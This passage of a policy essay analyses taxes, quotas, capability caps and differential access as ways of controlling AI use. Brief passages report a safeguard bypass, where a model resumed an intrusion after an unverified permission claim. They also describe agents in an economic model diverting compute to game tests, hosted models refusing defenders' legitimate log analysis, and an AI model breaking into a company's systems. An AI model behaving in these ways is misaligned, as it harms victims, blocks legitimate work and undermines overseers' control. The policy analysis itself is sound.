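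The same report offers a possible sign that restrictions work. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* says that the cases involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that only one, a distillation case, involved its stronger Fable or Mythos-class models. Better safeguards and tighter access may have kept attackers away from the stronger models. But those models also cost more, a government order kept Fable 5 off the market for part of the period, and attackers may not have needed them. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes a suspected ransomware operator who used Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model, during intrusions into six organisations.

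Attackers also choose cheap models when they could pay for better ones. The FBI examined attackers' installations of an open-source tool that can work with many models and found that the attackers mostly used DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The FBI attributed this to the models' combination of ability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards. A tax on frontier models would not have affected these attackers much.

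Developers' records leave out people who run models privately. DCNews' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă* describes an espionage group that installed a model on machines it had broken into, so commercial providers could not see its requests. If a new restriction led many attackers to run models privately, recorded misuse would fall even if actual misuse did not. These records also do not show how many attacks access controls have prevented, because that would require a comparison with similar attackers who faced no controls.

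### Giving defenders an advantage

Limits on access also affect the people who protect computer systems. A security team that wants to run AISI's simulated attack on its own network would face the same $1,000 tax or 100-day wait as an attacker. The team is worse off in one respect, because it can't legally use stolen accounts to avoid the limits.

Commey models how soon each group could find a substitute for a restricted model. In the paper's main example, sophisticated attackers take just over a year on average and defenders almost a year and a half. After one year, about 61% of these attackers have a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders. Almost no casual misusers do, because they have hardly any other way to get one. The restriction therefore holds back casual misusers the most and sophisticated attackers the least.

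These rates are assumptions, and Commey shows that which group finds substitutes faster can change. If defenders find them faster than sophisticated attackers, a restriction delays the attackers more. Even when attackers are faster, restriction can still be the better policy if casual misuse does enough harm or if open release causes irreversible losses. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the AI model under controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter. These percentages are shares of hypothetical cases rather than probabilities, and they depend heavily on the values allowed in Commey's model.

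Differential access is an attempt to avoid this trade-off by giving defenders more capability than attackers, or giving it to them earlier. How strict it is depends on the risk:

- For low-risk abilities, developers promote access. They might publish the model or pay for start-ups that protect power and water systems to use it.
- For medium-risk abilities, developers manage access through identity checks, monitoring and separate permissions for different functions. Approved security researchers might be able to ask for help that the model refuses to give the public.
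- For the most dangerous abilities, developers deny access by default. A developer or government might keep the model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences, so that a hospital benefits without ever having the model.

Developers would select defenders by how securely they can use the model and how many other people their work protects. A company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals could get access before any single hospital. This lets a small number of approved users protect many people, but a small hospital with old or customised software may still need separate help.

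Early access protects people only if defenders act on it in time. Commey gives the chance that a defender puts protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public:

Chance of success = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Suppose τ is six months, about as long as open-weight models take to catch up in cybersecurity. With Commey's main values, defenders need about five months on average and have a 60% chance of finishing in time. If they need a year on average, the chance drops to 32%. Doubling the head start would raise it only to 44%, so funding faster repairs may do more good than extending the restriction. In Commey's harder case, attackers need three months and defenders need two years, and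 defenders with a one-year head start succeed only 11% of the time.

Hospitals and similar organisations may well be this slow. Papadatos, who opposes publishing models with dangerous abilities, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. This is an argument for a longer delay, but also for giving the hospital's suppliers access as early as possible.

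Indiscriminate safeguards have already obstructed defenders. In July 2026 one of OpenAI's internal research models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Commey, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with hosted commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. This single incident doesn't show how often open-weight models help defenders when hosted ones refuse.

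Providers could vet such defenders and exempt them from the limits. Commey suggests an emergency mode for incident responders whose identity the provider has already checked, or an approved model that they keep on their own systems. The checks have to go beyond asking customers what they intend to do. In the ransomware case, Sonnet 4.6 stopped because the operator had no confirmed permission to enter a system, but continued in a new session after the operator claimed to have permission.

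Any vetting process makes mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are attackers. If the process catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else, it keeps out 90 attackers and 495 honest applicants. This result is far better than imposing a low quota on all 9,900 honest applicants, and an appeals process could help the 495. Providers would still need a quota, though a generous one, to limit the ten attackers who pass.

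### How a capability cap compares

A capability cap applies to every customer of the firms it covers, regardless of budget or patience. A criminal can't buy a model that no covered firm has built, or get access to it through a fraudulent account or stolen password, and a spy can't steal it.

A cap on building can also postpone the first demonstration of an ability, which is where the process in Sytsma's model begins. Access controls can only slow the ability's spread after that. Until the first demonstration, rivals have no outputs to copy and no proof that a particular method works. Better chips and public research would still make the ability cheaper to develop, so a cap also only causes a delay, though it could be longer than the four to seven months that open-weight models currently take to catch up in cybersecurity.

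A capability cap fails if a firm it does not cover builds a model above the cap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares Kimi K3 with American models on 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, its developer. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so they probably favor its model. Even so, an American cap at the level of Fable 5 would have left at least one foreign developer close behind and free to continue.

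It is uncertain how quickly such a developer would pass the cap. The measured lag describes how fast followers catch up with leaders who keep advancing, and some of those followers learn directly from the leaders. Anthropic alleges, for example, that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent their own customers' conversations through Claude and trained on its answers. Followers might advance more slowly without a leader to copy, but they could also gain customers and investment from the capped firms. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that overly broad or unpredictable American restrictions could push allies to build their own alternatives.

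A cap on what anyone may build also keeps capable models from defenders, and vetting can't exempt them from it. The signature scheme HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Mythos Preview helped to find its weakness, and nobody had yet deployed HAWK. A cap that prevented Mythos Preview would have kept it from attackers, but might also have let HAWK come closer to adoption with its weakness undetected.

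A cap on future models wouldn't stop misuse of those already available, either. Attackers used Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek's Flash models when both were well below the frontier. Stopping such misuse would take access controls, such as banning the ransomware operator's account or requiring better proof of permission.

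## Who gains and who loses when use is made dearer or scarcer?

A tax or quota that deters some attackers also harms honest users, and the size of that harm depends partly on the price they paid before. In the invented market for Model M, sellers competed, so the price was little more than the cost of supplying the last token. If a few companies with market power charge well above that cost, people use less AI than would be efficient even before a regulator acts.

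### How a socially minded company would price AI

Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, ask what a company should charge if it cares about society as well as profit. Their company has a monopoly over an AI that can do the work of people with a particular skill. (Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) The answer modifies Lerner's rule, the standard formula for a monopolist's price:

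(P − MC)/P = M/ε

P is the price, MC is the marginal cost of supplying one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. M sums up what the company cares about. It equals 1 if the company cares only about profit, and three other aims can change it:

- Concern for total welfare lowers M. At M = 0 the price equals marginal cost, so everyone who values a unit at more than it costs to supply can buy it.
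- Concern about inequality raises M if the AI competes with poor workers and lowers it if the AI competes with rich ones.
- Concern about disruption raises M, possibly above 1, because a higher price slows the fall in workers' wages. This effect fades as workers move to other jobs.

Suppose ε is always 2. The table gives the resulting price and compares use with its level at M = 0.

| M | Price as a multiple of marginal cost | Use, if M = 0 gives 100 |
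|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 56 |
| 1 | 2 | 25 |
| 1.4 | 3.33 | 9 |

Lehr and Restrepo then apply the rule to 525 American occupations. They assume that AI can replace the workers in each occupation at half their cost, and that 4% of the affected workers leave for other jobs each year. A company that cares only about profit sets its price 32% above marginal cost at launch and 50% above in the long run, once the competing workers have left. A company that would give up $1 of profit for $2 of benefit to the economy adds about 15% at launch. If it also cares about disruption, it adds 33% for AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers and 15% for AI that replaces the highest-paid, and eventually 20% for both.

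Inequality makes little difference to these prices. Cashiers are among the lowest-paid workers, but many share a household with someone who earns more, and on average their households are at the 42nd percentile of income. Protecting cashiers' wages is therefore a poor way to help the poorest households, many of which have no wages.

Lehr and Restrepo also calculate how much a government would add to the marginal cost of AI if it cared equally about welfare and disruption but not about profit. It would add 7% for AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers, less than 1% for AI that replaces the highest-paid, and nothing in the long run. A profit-seeking monopolist already adds 32%, so they conclude that a further tax would mainly hurt consumers and give workers only modest protection.

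A small tax does more damage in a monopoly than in a competitive market. Suppose a unit of AI costs $10 to supply. In a competitive market it sells for $10, so the first customer a small tax drives away valued it at barely more than $10, and society loses almost nothing. If a monopolist charges $20, the first customer to leave valued the unit at about $20, and society loses about $10.

When several suppliers compete, prices are closer to cost, so the case for a tax is stronger. Lehr and Restrepo leave out catastrophic risk and limit their conclusions to AI that is well aligned or narrow. In the monopoly example, a tax would still be worthwhile if the last unit sold did more than $10 of harm to other people.

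### When a charge can raise welfare

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models firms that buy computing capacity and give it to AI agents, which divert some of it to tasks the owners never authorised, such as gaming a performance test. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely an accident that destroys part of everyone's output becomes. Each firm treats that risk as beyond its control when it decides how much capacity to install.

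In a one-sector economy, firms install too much capacity if agents divert some of it and the extra risk doesn't feed back too strongly into further diversion. A small cut by all firms together then makes people better off. In Pinter's illustration, the market installs 1 unit of capacity, but welfare is highest at 0.86.

A second sector can reverse the result. If device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, so useful work in that sector pays better and agents there divert less capacity. In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert 61% of capacity in the software sector and 0.25% in the device sector. The table gives the effect of a small charge on capacity, per unit of the charge.

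| Sector charged | Change in total diversion | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Software | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Devices | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| Both | −0.256 | +0.022 |

A common charge also raised welfare slightly in all 27 variations that Pinter tried. At 10% of the marginal cost of installing capacity, the gain was worth as much as a 0.047% increase in consumption. The variations are invented economies with competitive firms, so they don't include the monopoly markup that drives Lehr and Restrepo's result. The charge also applies to installed capacity rather than tokens, and the government returns the money to households, so it is closer to a price version of a compute cap than to an access control.

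Uncertainty about harm can justify a charge even if no accident has happened. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each sector of the economy chooses when to switch to a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. But a sector that has already switched may be unable to switch back. It should switch only when:

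yearly gain > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the long-run loss if it couldn't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sector produces 100 a year with the old technology and 120 with the new one. After a disaster, the new technology would also do 180 of damage a year. The discount rate is 6% a year, and the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 3%. L is then 4,500. If μ is 20%, λ is 10% and η is 50%, the expected loss is 45 a year against a gain of 20, so the sector should wait. It should switch after about six years, when μ has fallen to 12% and the new technology's lead in output has grown. If the new technology improved by 5% a year instead, the sector should wait almost eight years, because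 the possible damage would grow faster too.

Firms that bear only part of the damage from a new technology will switch to it too early. Acemoglu and Lensman find that setting a separate tax for each sector can fully correct this, but a uniform rule generally can't. If separate taxes are impractical, a government can still help by banning the technology in the sectors where it could do most harm until the risk is low enough. For AI, this favours a high charge or a ban on uses such as controlling power grids, rather than a uniform tax on tokens.

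Their result depends on people learning about the danger just by waiting. Gans (2024) instead assumes that people learn by using the technology. Faster adoption can then be better if it is reversible, according to the summary of Gans's paper in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026).

Guerreiro and colleagues object to taxes for a different reason. Suppose a government taxes a developer for the harm its model turns out to do. A developer who thinks harm is a tenth as likely as the government does will expect to pay a tenth as much, and will release the model too readily. The government can't correct the rate without knowing what the developer believes. In their model, the government does better to control the release in two stages. It first decides whether to allow full release or require a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the trial's results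 to approve or withdraw the model. The trial is in effect a temporary quota, and it produces information that a tax would not.

### Who bears an AI tax

A company that pays a tax may pass some or all of it on to its customers. In the competitive market for Model M, a $2 tax raised the price by $1. In the monopoly example with ε at 2, the price is always twice the cost, so a $2 tax would raise the price by $4. If the demand curve were a straight line, the same monopolist would raise the price by only $1. A government therefore can't tell who will bear a tax without knowing how demand responds to price.

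Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that the burden of a tax could fall on lower-income users and on small companies that build products with other companies' models. A tax on API use also favours firms large enough to develop AI in-house. But they point out that a corrective tax often works by raising prices so that people cut back on a harmful activity. The burden on poorer users depends largely on what the government does with the revenue.

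In the Model M example, a $10 tax raised the price from $10 to $15 and halved daily use to 50 billion tokens. The daily effects are:

| Group | Gain or loss per day |
|---|---|
| 50,000 small customers | −$187,500 |
| 10 large customers | −$187,500 |
| Sellers | −$375,000 |
| Government | +$500,000 |
| Total, before counting any harm prevented | −$250,000 |

Each small customer loses $3.75 a day. If the government divided the tax revenue equally among all customers, each would get about $10, so small customers would gain overall. The government would have to pay each person rather than each account, or customers would open more accounts to collect more money. Faivre and Cen note that tax revenue doesn't automatically go to those who bear the cost unless the law reserves it for them. Even with a perfect rebate, the tax is worthwhile only if it prevents at least $250,000 of harm a day, or $5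 for every million tokens no longer used.

### The argument against a compute tax

The economist Simon Johnson has called a tax on computation a sensible way to slow automation. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht (2026) replies that it is about as bad as a tax can be by the usual standards of public finance. Computation is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection and much else, and a well-known result by Diamond and Mirrlees is that governments should tax final goods and leave inputs alone. Taxing inputs makes firms produce less than they could, which leaves less to redistribute. Data centres are also capital, which can move abroad, so part of the burden would fall on workers through lower wages.

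Albrecht accepts that a tax can correct a harm to outsiders but doubts that computation does harm on balance. Producers learn from one another's experience, and new AI tools lead to inventions by other firms, so the right policy might even be a subsidy. Taxable computation would also be hard to define in law, since a definition would be either narrow enough to avoid or broad enough to cover video games. The tax base is small, so raising much revenue would require a high rate, and the economic loss grows with the square of the rate.

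The works that favour charges address some of these points. The rule against taxing inputs assumes that their use doesn't harm outsiders, but in Pinter's one-sector economy it does. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, sectors also adopt the technology too early without a tax. Neither model establishes how large the harm from AI is or includes the benefits to other firms that Albrecht describes. The disagreement with Albrecht is therefore mostly about facts that nobody has measured.

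To address the problem of definition, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing something that meters already record, such as a data centre's electricity, though this would also tax computing unrelated to AI. Low revenue matters less if the tax is meant to pay for oversight. According to Faivre and Cen, the US budget for 2026 provided at least $55 million for AI research at the national standards agency, with up to $10 million for CAISI. A small tax could multiply that funding, even if it could never fund a basic income. They share Albrecht's concern about relocation, which is a reason to tax use in the customer's country.

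### Rationing by price, by queue or by official choice

When a control makes tokens scarce, the right to buy them at the old or a lower price becomes valuable. In the Model M example with a limit of 50 billion tokens a day, sellers would supply them for $5 per million and buyers would pay $15. The $10 difference, which comes to $500,000 a day, is the scarcity value. The method of rationing determines who gets it. The entries below follow from that example and general reasoning, since nobody has compared the three methods for AI.

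| Method | Who is served | Who receives the scarcity value | Effect on poorer users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Those who will pay $15 | The government under a tax or auction, or sellers under a price floor | They drop out first, but a rebate can compensate them |
| Queue | Those who can best afford to wait | Nobody, if people use it up in waiting, or else resellers | They gain only if their time costs them little |
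| Official choice | Those who meet the criteria | The chosen users, if the price stays at $5 | It depends on the criteria and on who can afford to apply |

Rationing by price gives the tokens to the customers who will pay most. Together, they would be willing to pay up to $875,000 a day. If officials instead chose at random among everyone willing to pay $5, that total would be $625,000. But willingness to pay depends on income as well as need. At a price of $15, a law firm willing to pay $18 to draft routine letters would get the tokens, while a rural clinic that can afford only $8 would not, even if it would use them to diagnose patients.

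A queue may be less fair than it seems, because software can wait all night at almost no cost, which would give customers with automated systems an advantage over people at a keyboard. Officials who decide who gets access can put a clinic first and exclude a wealthy attacker, but they have to judge the value of each use, and applicants have reason to lobby them.

Some of the strongest models are already available only to selected users. Leicht's *Cut Off* reports that when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave access to a short list of companies, nearly all American. OpenAI then limited the release of a similar cybersecurity model. Leicht expects future access to go routinely to US security agencies first, then to trusted defenders, then to firms that can pass strict identity checks. Start-ups and most foreign governments would come last, often with access only through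 a chatbot or another finished product. Companies that could hire lawyers and lobbyists would get access sooner.

Leicht forecasts that efficiency gains will make last year's abilities cheap while the frontier becomes more expensive. The price data support only part of this forecast, since cheap models have fallen in price quickly but flagship prices have shown no clear trend. The cost of a finished task could still rise if newer models use more tokens. The security limits Leicht describes apply however low the price is.

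### Countries that import AI

A higher AI price is worse for a country that imports its AI, because the extra money goes abroad. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a small country that imports AI from a monopolist. Once firms there adopt AI, they no longer need certain workers, who move into other jobs and push wages down. If the monopolist later raises its price a little, firms don't rehire those workers. Goods become more expensive, fewer firms survive and more income goes abroad. The displaced workers can therefore be hurt first by lower wages and then by higher prices.

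In Lehr and Restrepo's model, by contrast, a higher price for AI protects wages somewhat, because firms use a little less AI and human labor becomes scarcer. Which result applies depends on whether firms replace workers gradually or all at once. The double loss also occurs only if people spend enough on goods made with AI and displaced workers compete closely with others for the remaining jobs.

A tax differs from a monopolist's price increase because an importing country that collects the tax itself keeps the revenue. Suppose a fifth of the 50 billion tokens of Model M used each day go to countries with no laboratory of their own. A tax of $10 per million tokens on that use raises $100,000 a day. If the government of the laboratory's country collects it, foreign customers pay part of the tax and get none of it back. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens where the customer is, which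 would leave the revenue with the importing countries.

An importing country could instead try to cap the price. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a monopolist charges a fixed fee for access and a fee for each use, and when the government caps one, it raises the other. A price ceiling on tokens alone might therefore make subscriptions more expensive. A ceiling on both fees could raise national welfare, but a small country may struggle to impose one if the supplier can leave. Leicht suggests that such countries instead offer cheap energy for American data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models.

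A quota's effect on poorer countries depends on whether it applies per customer or per country. The per-customer quota on Model M lowered the price for small customers, and it would do the same for small customers abroad. A per-country quota would favour countries with small populations. A limit of 1 billion tokens a day would allow 100 tokens per person in a country of 10 million people, but only one per person in a country of a billion.

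### What a capability cap costs

A capability cap denies new uses to everyone, rich or poor, but doesn't make existing uses more expensive. The loss is the value of things that only a stronger model could do. Lehr and Restrepo extend their model to AI that creates new products, such as new proteins for medical laboratories, without replacing anyone. They find that neither inequality nor disruption is a reason to restrict such AI, so a cap on it has to be justified by other harms.

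Suppose customers would spend $40 billion a year on services from existing models and $10 billion on separate services that need a stronger one. If ε is 2 for all of these services, a monopolist's customers gain as much from each service as they spend on it, and the monopolist keeps half of their spending as profit. The table compares a cap that rules out the stronger model with a tax that raises all prices by 25%.

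| | Cap | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' loss on existing services | $0 | $8 billion |
| Customers' loss on new services | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Sellers' loss | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Government revenue | $0 | $4 billion |

Customers lose $10 billion a year under either the cap or the tax. Under the cap, the whole loss falls on people who needed the new services, such as patients waiting for a drug that only the stronger model could help design. Under the tax, most of it falls on people who use existing models. The total loss under the cap would be smaller if existing models could do part of the new work, and larger if the new services also benefited people who never buy AI.

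Poorer users may lose relatively little from a cap at first, because many couldn't have afforded the newest model anyway. If cheap models keep improving while the most capable models stay at the cap, these users eventually get the same abilities as everyone else. But they would still miss out on stronger models that would have become cheap later without the cap.

The loss from a temporary cap also depends on whether development continues. Acemoglu and Lensman find that when a technology is improving fast, a short delay in using it loses little, because most of its value lies in the future. With the earlier discount rate of 6% and improvement of 5% a year, waiting a year loses about 1% of the technology's long-run value if it keeps improving during the wait, ignoring what the old technology produces in the meantime. If the cap also stops the improvement, so that everything arrives a year late,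 the loss is almost 6%. Developers could reduce that loss by catching up quickly once the cap is lifted, but this would cause the sudden jump in capability that makes an overhang dangerous.

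## What do these controls do to competition?

The comparison between a cap and a tax held the number of sellers and their market power fixed, but either control can change both. A capability cap lets weaker firms catch up with the leaders, which tends to lower prices. A quota or price floor can raise prices and profits, much as a cartel does.

### Catching up under a capability cap

A capability cap restricts the leading laboratories first, because their rivals are still below it. Vipra and Korinek (2024), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, explain that few firms lead because training a frontier model is a huge fixed cost, while each extra answer costs little. A firm with many customers can therefore spread that fixed cost over more sales. They expected intense competition behind the frontier. The frontier has since become more crowded too. Products built on OpenAI's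 models took 69% of the generative AI market in 2023. By March 2026, the White House official Ryan Baasch counted at least five frontier laboratories that kept overtaking one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

An invented example shows what happens when a cap stops the leaders from improving. Suppose customers value a million tokens from the leader's model at $30 and from a follower's at $20, and each costs $10 to supply. The follower can't charge less than $10 without losing money. At that price its customers would be $10 better off, so the leader can charge almost $20 and still offer a slightly better deal. Each model's value rises by $10 a year until it reaches the cap, which is set at the leader's present level.

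| | Value of leader's model | Value of follower's model | Leader's price | Leader's margin | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $30 | $20 | $20 | $10 | $10 |
| After one year, with the cap | $30 | $30 | $10 | $0 | $20 |
| After one year, without it | $40 | $30 | $20 | $10 | $20 |
| After two years, with the cap | $30 | $30 | $10 | $0 | $20 |
| After two years, without it | $50 | $40 | $20 | $10 | $30 |

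The cap halves the price within a year, but customers gain no more than they would have without it, because they get a weaker model. After two years they are worse off, not counting any harm the cap prevents. A fall in price after a cap would therefore not by itself show that customers had benefited.

Prices would probably stay above running costs. Some firms would leave the market if they couldn't recover what they spent on training, and many customers would stay with a familiar supplier, just as many now pay more for closed models than for similar open ones. The remaining firms would compete on speed, reliability and finished products such as coding assistants. If the cap applied only to release, the leader's internal progress would put it ahead again as soon as the regulator lifted the cap.

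When a rival catches up, the leader also loses a source of money for safety work. If the leader sells 50 billion tokens a day, it now earns $500,000 a day above its running costs, and it would earn nothing above them once the rival catches up. A cap makes much capability research pointless, so the leader would save money there, but under pressure from rivals it might not spend the savings on safety. Reliability work would be the easiest to fund because customers want a model that doesn't delete their files, but they have less reason to pay for one that refuses to help other people make weapons.

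A regulator could require that spending, or let laboratories exceed the cap once they have a better safeguard, as Pachocki proposes. The second option would give each laboratory a commercial reason to develop one. That reason would be weaker if rivals could copy the safeguard and exceed the cap at the same time.

### When a limit on use works like a cartel

Without controls, sellers of Model M supply 100 billion tokens a day at $10 per million. If they formed a cartel, they would earn the most by selling 67 billion at $13.33. The table compares the sellers' daily profits before fixed costs such as training, assuming that those with the lowest costs supply the tokens.

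| Arrangement | Daily use | Buyers pay | Sellers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 100 billion | $10 | $500,000 |
| Cartel | 67 billion | $13.33 | $667,000 |
| Price floor of $15, or quota of 50 billion with free permits | 50 billion | $15 | $625,000 |
| Tax of $10, or the same quota with auctioned permits | 50 billion | $15 | $125,000 |

Sellers would earn almost as much under the floor or the free permits as in a cartel. The tax and the auction restrict use just as much, but they cut sellers' profits by three-quarters. A company that supports a quota for safety reasons should therefore be willing to accept an auction.

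Laboratories could also profit from an agreement to slow research. If two of them each spend $10 billion a year trying to overtake the other and neither gets ahead, each would save that money by stopping. They would keep the savings only if it was hard for other firms to catch up and undercut them.

The essay *OPEC for Tokens?* argues that US government controls on the release of new models act like a cartel. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary 30-day review before release, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its two strongest models, and OpenAI agreed to offer its newest model first to customers the government had approved. The essay accepts that the security concerns are genuine, but compares the effect to that of oil quotas because delaying better models supports the price of those already on sale.

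The essay's price evidence is weak. It reports that the price of a given level of capability had been falling about fiftyfold a year, but fell only about 6% in 2026 up to the time of writing. Most of that period came before the June order, so the order can't have caused most of the slowdown. The essay also lists other possible causes, including hardware costs.

A review may still favour large companies, because thirty days is a minor delay for a laboratory with an office in Washington and may be a serious one for a start-up. The essay cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries often acquire regulation for their own benefit, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI spent a record $1.6 million and $1.0 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. This spending doesn't show whether the companies wanted a barrier against rivals, because firms also lobby against rules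 that would hurt them.

*The “Safety” Cartel* raises a similar concern about voluntary standards, because a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes the same worry among lawmakers and smaller technology companies.

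The main security reply is that separate restrictions may achieve very little. Suppose four laboratories have equally capable models and would release them after one, three, six and six months. A foreign developer that can distill any one of them would wait only one month, but it would wait six if the laboratories jointly delayed release for that long. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes this argument for coordinated limited releases. It cites testimony by the head of the Frontier Model Forum that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation has helped to cut this lead to four to six months. Competition also pressures each company to release a model before it has finished testing.

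This reply explains why laboratories might need to act together, but not why they should keep any extra profit. The six-month delay that holds back a foreign developer also protects sales of the laboratories' existing models. A government could reduce this conflict of interest by setting the delay instead of leaving it to the laboratories, limiting its length, and letting new firms qualify on the same terms.

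### Why a price ceiling can lower quality

Price limits also affect quality when a seller has market power. Michael Spence's *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) shows that a monopolist whose price is fixed supplies too little quality. The firm considers the profit from customers that better quality would attract, but not the benefit to those who would have bought anyway. Lowering a price ceiling reduces the profit on each extra sale, so the firm has less reason to attract customers with quality. For an AI company, lower quality could mean slower answers, a shorter context (the amount of text a model can consider at once) or a weaker model under the same name.

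Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monopolist's customers want 10 × (20 + *s* − *P*) billion tokens a day, where *P* is the price per million tokens and *s* is the extra amount per million that they would pay for speed. Each million tokens costs $5 to supply, and the speed costs $10,000 × *s*² a day.

| | Price | Value of speed | Daily use | Consumer surplus per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | $15 | $5.00 | 100 billion | $500,000 |
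| Ceiling of $10 | $10 | $2.50 | 125 billion | $781,000 |
| Same ceiling, with speed kept at $5 | $10 | $5.00 | 150 billion | $1,125,000 |

The price ceiling helps customers here, but they gain more than twice as much if the regulator also stops the monopolist from slowing the service. A ceiling on its own can leave them worse off. If speed cost only 40% as much to provide, the monopolist would offer speed worth $25 and charge $25. Under a $15 ceiling, it would offer speed worth only $12.50, and consumer surplus would fall from $2 million to $1.53 million a day.

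A regulator would therefore have to specify the service as well as the price. This is difficult even for subscriptions already on sale. Two subscribers are suing Anthropic over its $100 and $200 monthly plans, which it advertised as offering five or 20 times more usage than a cheaper plan. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*, they allege that the plans delivered this much extra usage in each five-hour session but not under the weekly limits. Anthropic replies that reasonable customers would understand the claim to mean usage per session. Under a price ceiling, a company could tighten such limits without changing the advertised price.

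Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, find a related problem among firms that build products on other companies' models. In their model, one provider serves two competing firms, which use their own data to adapt its AI model for customers such as lawyers. Stronger price competition between the two firms lowers prices but gives them less reason to invest in adapting the model. This competition increases consumer surplus only when computation or data preparation is expensive. Subsidies for computation increase consumer surplus only when those costs are low.

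As computation becomes cheaper, promoting price competition may stop helping consumers, and subsidizing computation may start to help them. Policies that promote competition on quality, such as action against misleading claims, help consumers whatever computation costs, but they reduce the two firms' profits. If a regulator also wanted to restrain use, a computation subsidy would work against a token tax or quota.

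### When a provider competes with its customers

Many AI companies sell access to a model and also sell their own product built on it. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, for example, competes with assistants that use Claude through the API. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) models how such a company could harm rivals that depend on its model without raising its API price, a practice called vertical foreclosure. It could give them slower answers, lower rate limits or fewer features than it gives its own product.

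The company gains customers for its own product when rivals' products get worse, but it loses API revenue if those rivals close or move to another provider. In Besanson's model, the gap in service quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is:

Gap = (1/γ) × {α × m × s₀ × [(1 − s₀) + s] − p × ρ × η/q}

The first term is the gain from taking customers. α is the share of a product's quality that depends on the AI service, *m* is the profit margin on the company's own product, and s₀ and *s* are the market shares of that product and of each rival. The second term is the lost API revenue. *p* is the API price, ρ is the chance that a rival enters the market, η measures how strongly entry depends on service quality, and *q* is the quality that rivals receive. γ measures how fast the cost of better service rises.

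Suppose α is 0.8, *m* is 0.5, s₀ is 0.4 and *s* is 0.1. The first term is then 0.112. If the API price *p* is 0.15, ρ and η are both 0.5, *q* is 0.75 and γ is 1, the second term is 0.05 and the gap is 0.062. Raising *p* alone to 0.30 would shrink the gap to 0.012. A price ceiling on API access could therefore widen the gap, because the company would lose less revenue when it drove a rival away.

Besanson advises regulators to measure two differences, one of which is the gap in service between a company's own product and outside products that use the same model. Auditors would measure this gap by comparing delays, error rates and rate limits. Nobody was publishing such measurements systematically in April 2026, and there was no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code.

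The second difference, the tier gap, is how far the best model a company offers to everyone scores below the strongest model it has on stated benchmarks, as a share of the stronger model's score. Auditors would also record the share of paying customers who can't use the stronger model. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, Besanson put the tier gap in cybersecurity at 0.25 to 0.40 and the excluded share at about 95%. Both figures can change with each release, so regulators would have to keep updating them.

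The estimates for particular companies are less reliable than the mechanism. Besanson reports a service gap of 0.27 for Google, but with the values listed for Google, the formula gives at most 0.16 for any market shares. The model also has only one provider, while real developers can often switch between providers.

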